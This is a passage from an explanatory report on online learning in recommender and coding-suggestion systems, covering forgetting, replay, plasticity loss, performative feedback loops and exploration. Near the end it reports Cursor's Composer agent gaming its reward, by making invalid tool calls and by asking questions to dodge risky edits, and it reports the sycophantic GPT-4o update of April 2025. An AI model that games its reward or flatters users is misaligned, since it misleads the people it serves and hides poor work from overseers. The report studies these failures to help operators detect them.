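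They also built a model to exploit this pattern by training only its final layer on the newest images. It identified 82% of the next landmarks, more than the published methods they tested, but only 5% of landmarks from the whole stream so far. The model had overfitted to recent data, but its running score, the usual measure, was still high.

Hammoud and colleagues propose testing the model on examples slightly further ahead. They choose the smallest gap at which a rule that ignores the images does no better than chance, which was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for the locations. With this gap, accuracy fell by about 70 percentage points for models trained only on the newest landmarks. It hardly changed for models trained on a random sample of all past images, which then scored higher.

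The right gap is less obvious for user behaviour. If a shopper looks at five tents in a row, a live recommender can legitimately use the first four to predict the fifth. A test that skips the rest of the session would ignore this benefit, although a model with fixed parameters could get much of the same benefit by taking the latest actions as inputs. A sensible compromise is a gap equal to the time the real system takes to update its model with a user's action, which would be about 45 minutes for Yandex Music.

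### Baselines for a fair test

A test of online learning needs several comparisons, because each answers a different question:

| Baseline | What a better score shows |
|---|---|
| The same model, frozen at the start of the test | Newer data improve the predictions |
| The last outcome, or a recent average | The model has learned more than that outcomes tend to repeat |
| Daily retraining with equal tuning | Continuous updates improve on a good schedule |

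Monolith's replay test, for example, used only the first. If the frozen model and the online learner both receive users' latest actions as inputs, the comparison also separates the effect of new parameters from the effect of fresh inputs.

Equal tuning means that every method gets the same number of trials on the same early data. For the retrained model, the trials should vary the length of the training window as well as the learning rate. Otherwise the online learner may perform better only because it received more tuning.

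The methods being compared should also be trained on data from the same period. When Qiu and colleagues introduced a new optimiser at Pinterest, the production model had four more months of training, so they retrained a copy of it on the same days as the new one. The new optimiser's AUC was 0.10% higher than the retrained copy's but only 0.017% higher than the production model's. A comparison with the production model alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

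A test for overfitting to recent data should account for computing time. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) used a stream that kept moving while models trained, so slower methods had to skip examples. Under this condition, every method it examined did worse than a simple baseline that trains on both new and stored past examples.

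## Keeping older knowledge while learning new behaviour

A model that keeps training only on new data can lose patterns it will need again. Suppose shoppers click on 8% of toy ads in December and on 2% in every other month. An online learner with one weight for toy ads predicts about 8% by the end of December. In January the weight starts to fall. If the model has a memory of 2,200 impressions, the December data has almost no effect on its estimate after another 10,000 impressions. When the next December begins, the model predicts 2% and needs about 1,500 impressions to get halfway back to 8%.

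A separate weight for "toy ad in December" would solve this problem, because plain online gradient descent changes only the weights of active features. Forgetting therefore affects the parameters that old and new examples share, and a neural network has many of them. The embedding of a Christmas decoration hardly changes between seasons, but the dense layers are used in every prediction and adapt to ordinary shopping for eleven months. When the decoration returns, these layers may no longer produce correct predictions from its embedding. This loss of earlier patterns when a network trains only on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

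*Memento* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's ad models, when trained on a 30-day window, can lose more than half of their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier. *Memento* does not explain how this was measured. The loss appears among seasonal shoppers and people who buy infrequently, so it may not show in an average over all users.

### When forgetting helps

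Old knowledge is worth keeping only if the old behaviour still matters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *How to Retrain Recommender System?*, compared further training on new data alone with retraining on the full history. They used a simple model that multiplies user and item embeddings. For each test case, they gave the model 1,000 candidates and measured how often the item the user chose was in its top 20.

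On three weeks of clicks from the news service Adressa, the model trained only on new data succeeded in 37.8% of cases, and the fully retrained model in 16.3%. On more than ten years of Yelp visits to restaurants and other businesses, full retraining did better, with 41.4% against 35.3%. People's taste in restaurants evidently lasts longer than their interest in a news story. However, full retraining gave old articles the same weight as new ones, so a shorter training window would probably have done better on the news data.

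### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Forgetting shows up only if the operator tests the updated model on old cases as well as new ones. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose two scores for this. They train one model on an earlier period and another on both the earlier and a later period, then test both models on both periods:

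stability = 1 − (old model's score on old cases − new model's score on old cases)

plasticity = new model's score on new cases − old model's score on new cases

A stability below 1 means the new model has forgotten something. The trial used five-star book reviews from Goodreads, with 2013 as the earlier period and 2014 as the later one. To create a sudden change, Lavoura and colleagues gave half of the books in the 2014 data new identities. Stability was 1.04 for a method that recommends what similar users liked, 1.01 for a neural network and 0.99 for a model based on multiplied embeddings. Plasticity was 0.18, 0.28 and 0.28 respectively. So little forgetting is unsurprising, since the new models trained on both years. Their training data also included reviews from after the old test cases, which may have raised their scores.

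A direct count can reveal forgetting that an average score hides. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) takes the music sessions where an untrained language-model agent recommended the right item and counts how many the updated agent gets wrong. The updated agent got 3.29% wrong after one of the six rounds of online training and 4.23% wrong after the last, with no steady rise. These percentages match seven to nine failures among 213 sessions, so the variation between rounds is probably chance. The measure misses anything the agent learned in an early round and lost in a later one.

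### Replaying stored examples

Replay mixes stored examples into the new training data, so each update must also fit some old behaviour. The time-biased sampling described earlier is one way to choose these examples. Zhang and colleagues tested SPMF, which keeps a reservoir of past interactions. On the Yelp data, it raised the success rate from 35.3% to 37.5%, about a third of the gain from full retraining. On the news data, it lowered the rate from 37.8% to 36.5% because the old examples interfered with learning the new behaviour.

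Meta chooses the examples more carefully. For each group of recent cases, its system ranks stored ones by

α · (similarity of users) + β · (similarity of user to ad) − (1 − α − β) · (greatest similarity to an example already chosen)

The subtraction stops the system from replaying many near-identical purchases. The test used a conversion model already trained on more than 150 days of data. Chen and colleagues reset its embeddings, kept its dense layers and retrained it on the latest 35 days. Some versions also received examples up to a year old, equal to 25% of the training data.

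| Data in the second round of training | Change in normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Latest 35 days | −0.107% |
| Latest 35 days and random old examples | −0.120% |
| Latest 35 days and selected old examples | −0.195% |

Replaying randomly chosen old examples added almost nothing to the improvement, while replaying selected ones nearly doubled it. The selection favours old cases that resemble current ones, so it probably helps the model recover Christmas shopping patterns in November rather than retain them through June. That may be enough for a service that needs those patterns only in season.

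Meta also stores old behaviour outside the model's parameters. The system summarises each user's behaviour every day, groups the summaries by week, and keeps a year of them. For each ad request, it retrieves the relevant summaries and gives them to the ranking model as inputs. Further training cannot overwrite a stored summary, although it can change how the model uses it. In tests on recorded data, the most elaborate version reduced normalised entropy by 0.25% for clicks and 0.26% for conversions.

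In live tests, the whole system raised the click rate by 1% and the conversion rate by 1.2%. Meta replays training examples only for conversion models, so the extra clicks must come from the retrieved summaries. The extra conversions may come from either method.

### Penalising changes to important parameters

An operator who cannot store old examples can instead discourage changes to the parameters that old predictions relied on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the classic method. It minimises

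loss on new data + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_old,i)²

where w_old,i is a parameter's value before the update and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how sensitive the old predictions were to that parameter, and the usual estimate is the average squared gradient on old data. A parameter with a large F_i is expensive to move, while one with an F_i near zero can move freely.

The penalty protects outdated knowledge as firmly as useful knowledge. In *SA-CAISR*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by checking the old parameters against the new data. They keep a frozen copy of the old model and randomly leave out parameters that appear to conflict with current behaviour. They then train the updated model to fit the new data while keeping its internal summaries of users' histories close to those of the filtered copy.

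They compared this method with several alternatives on two sets of shopping sessions (Diginetica and Yoochoose), visits to places (Gowalla) and reviews of sports equipment (Amazon). The replay method in the test, ADER, stores a selection of representative interactions. The table shows how often the next item was among each model's top 20 recommendations:

| Method | Diginetica | Yoochoose | Gowalla | Amazon |
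|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on new data only | 39.4% | 68.9% | 61.8% | 21.9% |
| Full retraining | 44.8% | 69.0% | 72.1% | 20.2% |
| EWC | 38.1% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 20.8% |
| ADER (replay) | 46.3% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 21.8% |
| SA-CAISR | 48.0% | 71.2% | 72.4% | 22.3% |

EWC did worse than unprotected training on two of the four datasets, which suggests that it retained knowledge that was no longer useful. Replay beat full retraining on three datasets. Its main drawback was memory, as ADER needed 53–92 gigabytes while every other method needed less than 2.5. SA-CAISR took 17 to 138 minutes to train, compared with 12 to 116 for training on new data only and 172 to 380 for full retraining.

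These results concern incremental updates, since each model could make up to 100 passes through a day, a week or a longer block of data. Song and colleagues also removed from the test any items that had not appeared in earlier periods, so the comparison shows little about how well each method handles new products.

### Learning how to merge old and new models

Another approach trains a new model on the latest data and then combines it with the old one. A weighted average is the simplest way:

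merged parameters = α · old parameters + (1 − α) · new parameters

One value of α cannot suit every user, because some users' tastes have changed and others' have not. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a small neural network to merge the old and new embeddings. For each user or item, the network receives both embeddings and their element-by-element product. Its filters can learn simple comparisons. For example, a filter with weights −1, 1 and 0 subtracts the old value from the new one, which measures how far a taste has moved. Further layers turn these comparisons into the merged embedding.

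At the end of each period, the system tests the model from the previous merge on that period's data. It then adjusts the merging network so that the previous merge would have predicted those data better, and uses the adjusted network for the next merge. In this way, the network learns which kinds of change tend to last.

This method had a success rate of 45.0% on the news data and 47.5% on Yelp, better than both full retraining and training on new data alone. When the merging network learned from the current period instead of the next one, performance was 19% worse on one dataset and 35% worse on the other. Much of the method's advantage thus comes from learning to predict the next period.

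An update on the Yelp data took about 90 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for training on new data only. Full retraining took 1,458 seconds at the first test period and 1,749 at the seventh, because the history grew. The model's only parameters were user and item embeddings. A modern ranker's dense layers would also need to be merged, and the experiment did not test this.

### Updating only part of the model

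A system can limit forgetting by keeping most of the model fixed between full retrainings. *Lambda Learner* (Ramanath, Salomatin and colleagues, 2021) describes how LinkedIn does this for ads in its members' feeds. A large base model, which combines neural networks and decision trees, learns general patterns from 14 to 30 days of data. LinkedIn retrains it from scratch every few days. Small linear models for each ad, campaign and advertiser add corrections to the base model's score. Most advertisers' corrections need to change quickly, and a new advertiser's corrections start with no data.

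Before Lambda Learner, LinkedIn retrained the small models every six to eight hours. Preparing the data and training could take 8 to 24 hours, while a new campaign can reach thousands of impressions in a few minutes. Lambda Learner updates only the small models, from batches of new clicks and non-clicks. For a single coefficient w, it minimises

loss on the new batch + (δ/2) · H · (w − w_old)² + (λ/2) · w²

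The middle term is a penalty that replaces all the old data. H, the curvature of the past loss, measures how sharply that loss would rise if the coefficient moved away from its old optimum, w_old. The forgetting factor δ weakens this penalty at every update. The last term penalises large coefficients.

After the update, the system recalculates the curvature:

H ← δ · H + Σ p(1 − p) · x²

The sum runs over the new batch, p is the predicted click rate, and x is the input. H therefore grows with the amount of recent evidence.

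Suppose an advertiser has 10,000 impressions with a click rate of 5%, which gives an H of about 475. A new batch contains 20 clicks from 200 impressions, a rate of 10%. With δ = 0.95 and no penalty on large coefficients, the prediction rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%. For an advertiser with just 100 earlier impressions, H is about 4.75, and the same batch raises the prediction to 8.7%. Like EWC, the method protects estimates supported by a lot of evidence, but its protection fades over time.

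With several coefficients, H is a matrix that also records how they interact. LinkedIn stores only the diagonal, one number per coefficient, and found that this did not reduce accuracy. Each small model takes less than a second to update. An update can begin after a set number of impressions or a set time, or when a new ad's coefficients are still very uncertain.

Ramanath and colleagues tested Lambda Learner by replaying recorded clicks. They compared a model updated hourly with one left fixed for 72 hours, measuring AUC every 15 minutes and averaging over many starting times to remove daily cycles. The fixed model clearly deteriorated, while the updated one showed no significant loss. They published only rescaled scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. Lambda Learner also began to outperform full retraining of the small models once retraining took eight hours, and its lead was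 significant at delays of 16 and 24 hours.

Performance was similar for most update intervals but weaker with half-hourly updates. Ramanath and colleagues suggest that frequent updates reduce delay but rely more often on the quadratic approximation of the old loss. The fixed forgetting factor may be another reason. With δ = 0.95, old data lose half their weight after about 13.5 updates, which takes less than seven hours with half-hourly updates but four and a half days with updates every eight hours.

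A separate test supports this explanation. The best value of the forgetting factor δ was closer to 1 for short update intervals, when each batch was small, and lower for long ones. An operator who changes the update interval should therefore retune δ, or at least adjust it so that past data keeps its influence for the same number of hours.

In live use, engagement with new advertisers' content rose by 1.76%, their cost per click fell by 0.55%, and the platform's revenue rose by 2.59%. Existing advertisers saw smaller improvements. Better predictions were only part of the cause. LinkedIn draws each small model's coefficients at random from their range of plausible values, so an ad with little data sometimes scores high enough to be shown and tested. Faster updates narrow that range sooner, so the system wastes fewer impressions on poor ads. Ramanath and colleagues do not separate these two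 effects or give margins of error.

In a system that uses partial updates, a full update can erase recent learning. The retrained small models were trained on data that are already hours old, so deploying them as they are would discard what the system has learned since. LinkedIn prevents this by replaying the last few hours of data on top of each new version. At Meta, a similar fault for a time reverted video embeddings to an older state every hour.

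Other systems divide the fixed and changing parts differently. Monolith updates embeddings within minutes and dense layers daily. Recommenders built on large language models can keep the language model fixed and train adapters, which are small corrections with far fewer parameters. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) trains such a recommender on successive blocks of data, and treats users' preferences in each block as a mixture of lasting and new ones. In any such design, the fixed part limits what the updates can learn. For example, LinkedIn's small models can correct the score for one advertiser but cannot add a new interaction between members' interests to the base model.

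### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it affects new patterns rather than old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it with a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which required a network to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates it did worse.

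One of their tests was closer to online learning. The network saw each of 60,000 images of handwritten digits once, and then the researchers rearranged the pixels to create a new task and repeated the process. Accuracy rose over the first few tasks and then fell steadily through the rest of the 800.

Three changes inside the network accompanied the decline:

- Some units (the small calculations that make up a layer) output zero for every input. Their gradients are then zero too, so they stop learning. Up to a quarter of units died in this way in the digits test.
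- The weights grew steadily larger, which can slow learning.
- The remaining units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct signals to build on.

Adam and dropout made the problem worse, while penalising large weights helped. The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units with fresh random ones. It measures a unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the size of its outgoing weights. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb existing predictions, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one network, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

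These tasks changed far more abruptly than most user behaviour does. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the abruptness matters. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new ones. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. Larger steps gave results in between.

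But gradual change does not fully protect against plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues also found it in a slowly changing task, although that network had only five hidden units, too few to represent the right answer even before any loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it even with unchanging data. A language model with 27 million parameters reached the study's threshold for plasticity loss after 475 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of unchanging data, compared with 320 billion of changing data. Smaller models reached the threshold sooner.

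A large recommender whose users change gradually may therefore run for a long time before it loses plasticity, but these experiments used images, artificial tasks and text, not clicks. Lavoura and colleagues' plasticity score measures the benefit of one retraining, not the effect of years of updates, so it does not supply the missing evidence. An operator could check by training a fresh copy on recent data. If the fresh copy soon predicts better than the long-running model on the same inputs, the long-running model may be losing plasticity.

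### Warm starts and resets

Retraining can also produce a less accurate model if it begins from the previous model's parameters, known as a warm start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared it with one trained on all the data from random parameters. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started classifier was right on 74.4% of new images and the other on 78.0%. On a harder dataset the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%.

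The two halves came from the same source, so drift cannot explain the gap. When the data arrived in batches of 1,000 images, the gap widened as training went on. Ash and Adams found settings that removed it, but training with them took about as long as training from scratch. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost at most about one percentage point. LinkedIn's small linear models also have a convex loss, so training can safely start from their old values.

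Their remedy for neural networks, called shrink and perturb, begins each round of training with

w ← λ · w_old + random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes the model less confident without erasing what it has learned. It also balances the training, because a warm-started network otherwise gets much larger gradients from new examples than from familiar ones.

Evidence from advertising favours a more drastic reset, at least for embeddings. In Meta's test of replay, multiplying the embeddings by 0.1 reduced normalised entropy by 0.155%, while resetting them completely reduced it by 0.195%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the shrunken embeddings still held traces of old outcomes, which encouraged overfitting. They added no noise and left the dense layers unchanged, so the result does not contradict Ash and Adams.

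A warm start may do less harm in click prediction than in these image tests. The image classifiers were trained on the first half of the data hundreds of times before the rest was added, while most click models are trained on each example once. An operator with a long-running neural network still has good reason to train a new one from scratch occasionally and compare the two before discarding either.

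### Sudden training divergence

An online learner can also fail within minutes if its updates start to overshoot. Near the best value of a parameter, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by

1 − η · h

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the error halves at each step. If the curvature rises to 30, the factor becomes −2, so each step overshoots and doubles the error. Twenty such steps would multiply it by about a million. Training has then diverged.

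The curvature of a neural network can rise during training because its layers multiply one another. If a weight in a dense layer grows, the embeddings it multiplies receive larger gradients, and as those embeddings grow, the weight receives larger gradients too. An abrupt change in user behaviour may also raise curvature. Liu and Mou found that a measure of curvature stayed lower when tasks changed gradually. A learning rate that is safe in ordinary weeks may therefore be too high after a sudden shift.

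Faulty data can have the same effect. If a program starts to record prices in cents, a price of €10 arrives as 1,000, and the gradient for that input is 100 times as large as it should be. Engineers often limit the damage by rejecting inputs outside their normal range and by gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size.

Learning rates that shrink with the sum of squared gradients offer some protection, since a huge gradient reduces the size of its own step. But the reduction is permanent. A single faulty gradient of 1,000 would cut the learning rate in the earlier example from 0.004 to 0.0001, and the weight would barely change afterwards, even once engineers had corrected the data. A rollback should therefore restore these sums along with the weights.

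### Predictions that change for no useful reason

Two versions of a neural network can disagree even if user behaviour has not changed. Anil and colleagues report that training the same model twice, with identical settings and data, can produce very different results. A network's loss has many low points, and small random differences in training, such as the starting values, determine which one it reaches. The two versions may have almost the same average accuracy but make different predictions for individual ads.

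These differences can change what users see. Suppose two ads have true click rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, and each version of the model makes an independent random error of about 5% of the click rate for each ad. Two equally accurate versions would rank the ads differently 41% of the time. In an auction, the prices advertisers pay would also change. The variation makes experiments harder to interpret too, since a new design may look better merely because of a lucky training run.

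An operator can measure the unnecessary part of the difference between model versions by training two copies on the same data from different random starts. If successive versions in service differ no more than these copies do, new behaviour is probably not the cause. A continuously updated model avoids the jump caused by replacing one independently trained network with another, until its operator replaces it with a newly trained one.

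Averaging four independently trained copies of a model would halve the random variation in predictions, but training and running them takes four times the computation. Anil and colleagues consider large groups of models too computationally demanding for Google's ads, so they use smoother activation functions instead. An activation function turns a unit's input into its output, and the usual choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. Google found that smoother functions made predictions from repeated training runs more similar. Starting from the previous version's parameters or penalising departures from its predictions would also keep versions closer together, but both can hold back changes needed to keep up with users' behaviour.

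## When the model shapes the data it learns from

A deployed model influences its own future training data. A recommender gets feedback only on the items it shows users. If it wrongly predicts that nobody wants a video, it stops showing the video and never gets the clicks that would correct the mistake. Overestimates usually correct themselves, because the system keeps showing the item and users ignore it.

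Fast updating makes it easier for a chance result to become permanent. Suppose a service always shows the ad with the higher estimated click rate. An established ad has a rate of 5%, and a new one has a true rate of 6%. If the system estimates the new ad's rate from its first 20 impressions alone, there is a 29% chance that it records no clicks and drops the better ad for good. If it waits for 500 impressions, the chance of an estimate below 5% is about 15%. Real models lower this risk by starting a new ad from a sensible estimate and adjusting it gradually, but an ad still produces no data once the system stops showing it.

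### Predictions that change outcomes

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations can likewise create interest in an item. In such cases, the model itself causes concept drift.

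Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that follows when an operator deploys a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then picks

θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its deployment produces. Retraining it by this rule therefore returns the same parameters.

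Suppose a shop predicts daily orders for a product and displays products with high predictions more prominently. Mean orders are 10 + 0.5 times the prediction. With squared error as the loss, each retraining sets the next prediction to the observed mean. If the first prediction is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, the value at which the prediction equals mean orders (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). The gap to 20 halves with each retraining and is below 0.1 after eight.

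With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. The only stable value is −50, and every retraining moves the prediction further from it. In a real shop, the stock or the number of customers would eventually stop the growth.

A higher prediction can also lower the outcome it predicts. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a long delay, so the mean delay is 10 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction. The stable prediction is about 4.5 minutes. Full retraining from a prediction of 5 gives 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings keep growing. An online learner that moves only halfway to each new mean gives 4.5 and then 4.55, and settles there. Small steps can therefore prevent overshooting, but in the shop with a factor of 1.2 they only slow the growth.

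Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the gap by at most ε·β/γ. In the shop, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5 or 1.2, so the theorem matches the two results above. A similar theorem covers a single gradient step per deployment, which is closer to online learning, but it requires a smaller ε.

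Retraining is guaranteed to converge only under strict conditions. If the loss is convex but its curvature can fall to zero, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly the predictions affect the data. A sharp threshold can have the same effect. If the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one-half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A logistic regression meets the curvature condition only with a penalty on large weights, such as the λ2 term in FTRL-Proximal. Neural networks do not meet it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that retraining has no guarantee of convergence when any condition fails.

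The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But users change for reasons unrelated to the model too, and an operator who sees only the data can't easily tell those changes from the ones the model caused.

### A stable model may not be the best one

Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why a stable model can be improved on. Suppose half of a service's users have a 70% chance of liking an item and the other half have a 30% chance. The prediction raises or lowers each user's chance by 0.2 times the prediction's distance above or below 50%. Retraining settles at predictions of 75% and 25%, which are exactly right. For the first group, 70% + 0.2 × (75% − 50%) = 75%, and the same calculation gives 25% for the second.

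Predictions of 83% and 17% would lower the loss, measured as average squared error, from 0.188 to 0.183. They are badly calibrated, since the true chances become about 77% and 23%, but they make users easier to predict by pushing those chances closer to 100% and 0%. Retraining never finds these values because it treats the data as given. "Best" here means only the lowest prediction loss, and users might reasonably prefer the stable model.

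The stable parameters are at most 2Lε/γ from the best ones, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to the data. The distance is therefore small when predictions have a weak effect on behaviour. It can be large in other cases, and *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes adding a penalty to the training loss so that retraining settles at the best model.

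### Narrowing interests

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests change in response to recommendations. At each of 5,000 steps, the system chose 5 of 100 items to recommend. The user was more likely to click on items that interested them more. After a click, the user's interest in the item changed by δ, and without a click it changed by −δ. Each item had its own δ, of at most 0.01 in either direction. δ was positive for about half the items, so clicks strengthened interest, and negative for the rest, so clicks weakened it, as when people tire of something.

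They compared five ways of choosing items and measured how fast the user's interests moved away from their starting values:

| Method | Items it shows | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the highest δ | Fastest |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, known exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draw from their plausible click rates | Third |
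| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Untried items, then those with the highest plausible click rate | Fourth |
| Random | Any | Slowest |

The recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items under every method except random choice. This happened even with the two oracles, which had perfect information, so greater accuracy did not prevent it. The optimal oracle also gets the most clicks in the long run, so an operator who wants to slow the narrowing has to give up some clicks.

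How far this applies to real users depends on whether exposure strengthens their interests. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k. With k = 0.01, interest grows 145-fold over 500 showings, but with k = −0.01 it falls to less than 1% of its starting value. Jiang and colleagues did not estimate k from real behaviour, and they note that interests are hard to measure because nobody can observe them directly. They also treat items as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, which infers one user's interests from the behaviour of others. The simulation also did not vary how often the models learned, so it is not evidence that faster updates narrow interests faster.

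### Exploration and its cost

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them, even when others have a higher predicted click rate. The simplest form fills a small share of places at random. UCB instead ranks items by

average click rate + √(2·ln f(t) / n)

where n is how often the system has shown the item and f(t) grows slightly faster than the number of steps t. The second term is large for rarely shown items and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

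Thompson sampling draws a click rate for each item from the range that its record makes plausible. The earlier ads had 3 clicks from 12 impressions and 30 from 100. If every click rate was equally plausible at the start, the first ad gets the higher draw about 42% of the time, despite its lower average click rate. This soon happens less often if further impressions confirm the lower rate. LinkedIn's Lambda Learner also uses Thompson sampling, in a form suited to its small linear models.

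A little randomness can make narrowing worse. When Jiang and colleagues added slight noise to the oracle's ranking, interests became extreme faster, because the noise surfaced items whose appeal grew quickly with clicks. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. A growing catalogue helped more. With UCB, interests almost stopped drifting when the catalogue grew from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps. With Thompson sampling, the catalogue had to grow to about 50,000 items, and with either oracle, interests kept drifting at every growth rate they tried. Exploration therefore seems to work best in services that keep adding items.

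Exploration immediately reduces clicks. If a service fills 2% of its places at random, and random items get a 1% click rate instead of the usual 5%, it loses 1.6% of its clicks. Tencent gained about the same percentage in browsing time when it removed a 20-minute delay from its updates, although clicks and browsing time are not directly comparable. UCB and Thompson sampling should lose fewer clicks than random choice because they stop testing items that are clearly poor. But random places also give the operator test data that do not depend on the model's choices.

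### Code suggestions that learn from acceptance

A language model that learns from users' reactions faces the same problem, because users can react only to what it wrote. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two such systems. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the programmer can accept or ignore a suggestion, and that the model can also suggest nothing.

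Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suggesting an edit therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

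The calculation behind each update assumes that the current model produced the suggestions. After an update, Cursor must therefore deploy the new model and collect users' reactions to its suggestions before training again. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Although Cursor calls this online reinforcement learning, it is closer to frequent incremental updating.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often. For example, if the earlier acceptance rate was 30%, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. Cursor did not compare the model with one trained on the same reward from stored data, so the contribution of frequent updates is unknown.

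Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub originally optimised its own assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company's *The road to better completions* reports that this could favour many short and simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

### A coding agent that exploited its reward

Cursor's second system, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's parameters, and tests the new version before releasing it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response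 times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and does not say how long the A/B tests lasted.

Composer also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Suppose a successful task earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Real attempts then earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns no penalty. Training therefore made invalid calls more common on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

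The second fault was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking the user a question carried no risk. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults more likely but also easier to notice, because real users complain when the agent stops being useful. This is plausible for a coding agent, whose users soon discover whether the code works, but less convincing when users like the behaviour that should worry the operator.

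### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a periodic update, one of a handful since the model's launch in May 2024, and not online learning, but it shows what can happen when users' reactions become a training signal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. To see how a change in weights can favour flattery, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins by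 0.74 to 0.69. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

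The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case is evidence that ratings can favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not measure how much the ratings contributed. The update also combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about each user. A service that updated every few hours from the same ratings could pass similar A/B tests many times in a row, with each version slightly more flattering than the last. Comparing the current version with one from several months earlier would make this gradual change easier to see.

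### Recommender agents and simulated users

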